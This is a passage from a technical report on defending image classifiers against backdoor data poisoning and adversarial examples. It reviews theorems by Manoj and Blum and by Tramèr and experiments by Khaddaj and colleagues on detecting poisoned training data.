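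Suppose the training data contains a stop sign labelled "stop" and a second stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". To fit the first example, a robust classifier must call that sign "stop" even with the sticker added. To fit the second, it must call a stop sign with the same sticker "speed limit", because leaving an image unchanged counts as an allowed patch. With enough examples of both kinds, no classifier can do both, so the robust loss stays high. Manoj and Blum prove that a defender with enough data can therefore either learn a classifier that resists the backdoor or see from the high loss that the data is corrupt.

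They tested this on all ten handwritten digits, outside the conditions of the proof. The trigger was a faint X in the top-left corner that changed pixels by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adversarial training used the same limit. The third column is calculated from their figures, assuming that the network never predicts a poisoned image's false label and classifies clean digits as well as before.

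| Poisoning rate | Robust training loss | If every poison is an error | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 100% | 0% |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 100% | 5% |

At poisoning rates up to 20%, the calculation closely matches the measured loss, so the network seems to have ignored the false labels. Weng and colleagues also trained on digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, yet their sticker became more effective. Their poisons had correct labels, so they lacked the conflict that Manoj and Blum rely on, and the sticker probably changed pixels by more than 0.3.

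The robust loss can only flag a whole dataset, and the defender has to know what loss to expect from clean data. A poisoning rate of 1% would raise the loss by about 0.01, less than the sampling error of 0.02 that Manoj and Blum give for their estimates.

The near-equivalence of filtering and robust learning is a separate result, which this test does not examine. It has two directions:

- Filtering gives robust learning. Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Then minimising the robust loss on that set gives a classifier that also resists the allowed patches on new data.
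- Robust learning gives filtering. Suppose at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, and a learning method produces a robust classifier even from data with twice the actual share of poisons. Then the defender can use such classifiers to select a subset that is safe to train on. Roughly, a robust classifier recognises the stop sign under the sticker, so it contradicts the false label.

For example, filtering a set with 10% poisons in the second direction requires a method that tolerates 20%. Manoj and Blum attribute this gap to their analysis.

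Here, filtering counts as successful if training on the remaining data gives a robust classifier, however many poisons the filter misses. This definition itself brings the two problems close together, and a filter with a high AUROC may still fail by this standard. The result also doesn't cover clean-label poisons or attacks without a trigger.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a similar link for adversarial examples. Let d be any measure of distance between inputs that obeys the triangle inequality. A model with a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. From such a model, one can build a classifier that needs no option to reject and is robust at distance ε/2, on at least as many images:

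1. Run the model on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose a model with a detector is robust on a photo of a frog at ε = 2.9, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. An attacker changes the photo by a distance of 1.45, and the model rejects the result. The search covers everything within 1.45 of the altered photo, so it must find an accepted input, because that range includes the original photo, which the model accepts. Any input it finds is at most 1.45 + 1.45 = 2.9 from the original, so the model must label it "frog".

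This classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to do the search efficiently for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a detector that implies an unusually robust classifier deserves suspicion. One detector's published results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

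The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers better than the best then known. Five of the 12 appear earlier in this report. For each one, the table compares the accuracy implied at half the tested distance with the best classifier's accuracy.

| Detector | Dataset | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Digits | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 43% | 36% |
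| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |
| Noise and step count | ImageNet | 7% | 5% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested fixed attacks, whereas the theorem concerns the worst possible attack. The last row fits this explanation, since Yu, Hu and colleagues attacked their own noise and step-count detector with full knowledge of it, and their results imply almost nothing surprising.

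Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an inefficient detector robust at ε, which rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. This detector may reject some clean images, which can lower its accuracy on them. Results for methods with a proof of robustness fit the factor of two well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at pixel changes of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

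Many backdoor triggers fall outside the theorem because patch size isn't a distance. If a 3-by-3 sticker is added to one corner of a 32-by-32 image and then another to the opposite corner, each step changes a patch of nine pixels. The triangle inequality would limit the combined patch to 18 pixels, but the smallest square covering both stickers is the whole image, which has 1,024.

The definition of robustness covers every input within ε, whether the attacker found it by search or planted a backdoor that responds to it. A model with a detector that met the definition would therefore handle both adversarial examples and backdoor triggers within ε, a consequence Tramèr does not discuss. But tests on a clean network can't show that a backdoored one meets the definition, because each guarantee applies to one particular model.

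### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Both theorems assume that the defender knows which alterations the attacker may make. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) consider a defender who doesn't know this. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the predictions of a model trained on this data towards "cat". But the same dataset could have come from photographers who took pictures of cats wearing hats. A detector must give the same result for identical data, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

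Some triggers work even when no attacker has interfered with training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Under this report's definitions, the altered picture is an adversarial example, because nobody poisoned the data. But the ball works the same way a trigger does, through a feature the model learned from its training images.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples like these rather than a formal impossibility proof. They conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisons separate from clean images in feature space. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisons don't help accuracy on clean images. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still describes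 existing defences as relying on restrictive assumptions, such as a high poisoning rate.

Granziol gives a mathematical case in which one such assumption fails. A defender might expect a backdoored model to be unusually sensitive to changes in the trigger's direction. In a model that approximates very wide networks, the squared gradient that the poisons add at a triggered input is

(r² / ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

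where r is the distance from the triggered input to the poisons, ℓ the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar, and Δf the change in output that the backdoor causes. Δf is proportional to exp(−r²/2ℓ²). If r falls from ℓ to 0.1ℓ, the backdoor's effect rises from 61% to 99.5% of its maximum, while the squared gradient falls by a factor of about 37. The closer the triggered input is to the poisons, the better the attack works and the weaker this signal becomes. In the tests on deep networks, too, attacks succeeded at poisoning rates too low for this signal to reveal the trigger.

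### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average margin for the listed label on examples with φ, when the training set contains k other examples with it. The strength of φ is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A red square is a strong feature if adding one more training picture with the square noticeably raises the model's confidence in the attacker's label on other pictures with the square. Sky is a weaker feature because adding one more picture with some sky changes the model's predictions on other pictures with sky very little. The defender looks for the group of examples that most strongly support one another's labels, compared with equally large groups that share some other feature.

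To estimate the feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then used a linear model to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction on every other image. When they defined the feature using the true set of poisons, its estimated strength separated poisons from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven of eight experiments.

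In the eighth, with 2,500 mislabelled poisons, the AUROC was 0.61. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisons, which was enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was near zero. When each network trained on only 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.99. An effective attack must have a high strength at some number of poisons, but the defender has to measure it near that number.

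The practical detector must also find the group without knowing which images are poisoned, and its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Removing the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in the saturated-backdoor experiment, still stopped the attacks. Accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to at least 83% in every experiment.

An ordinary adversarial example doesn't meet the assumption. Its perturbation appears in no training image, so the defender has no group of training examples from which to measure its strength. The defender might instead measure the natural feature that the perturbation imitates. Weng and colleagues cite work that attributes adversarial examples partly to patterns that are predictive but too brittle for people to recognise. If thousands of images share such a pattern, one more should hardly change the model, and the pattern would count as weak. This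 is an inference, because Khaddaj and colleagues measured only planted triggers. The assumption fits better when an adversarial attack finds a planted backdoor, or when the attacker puts the perturbations into the training data.

### Why the theorems do not imply a shared signal

Together, the two sets of theorems show how success at filtering poisoned data leads, in principle, to success at detecting adversarial examples. Suppose the attacker's allowed patches are all changes of size up to ε, and these never alter an image's true class. Manoj and Blum's result implies that a good enough filter for poisoned data lets the defender train a classifier robust at ε. Tramèr's converse implies that this classifier gives a run-time detector of adversarial examples at 2ε.

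But the final detector doesn't use the filter's score. Whether the filter relies on loss curves, neighbours' labels or an informant's list of poisons, the detector works by checking whether the classifier's label changes for nearby inputs. A defender who started with clean data could build the same detector without any filter. The theorems tie both detection problems to robust learning, but they treat the original detectors as black boxes, so they can't show that the two attacks shift the same score, let alone in the same direction.
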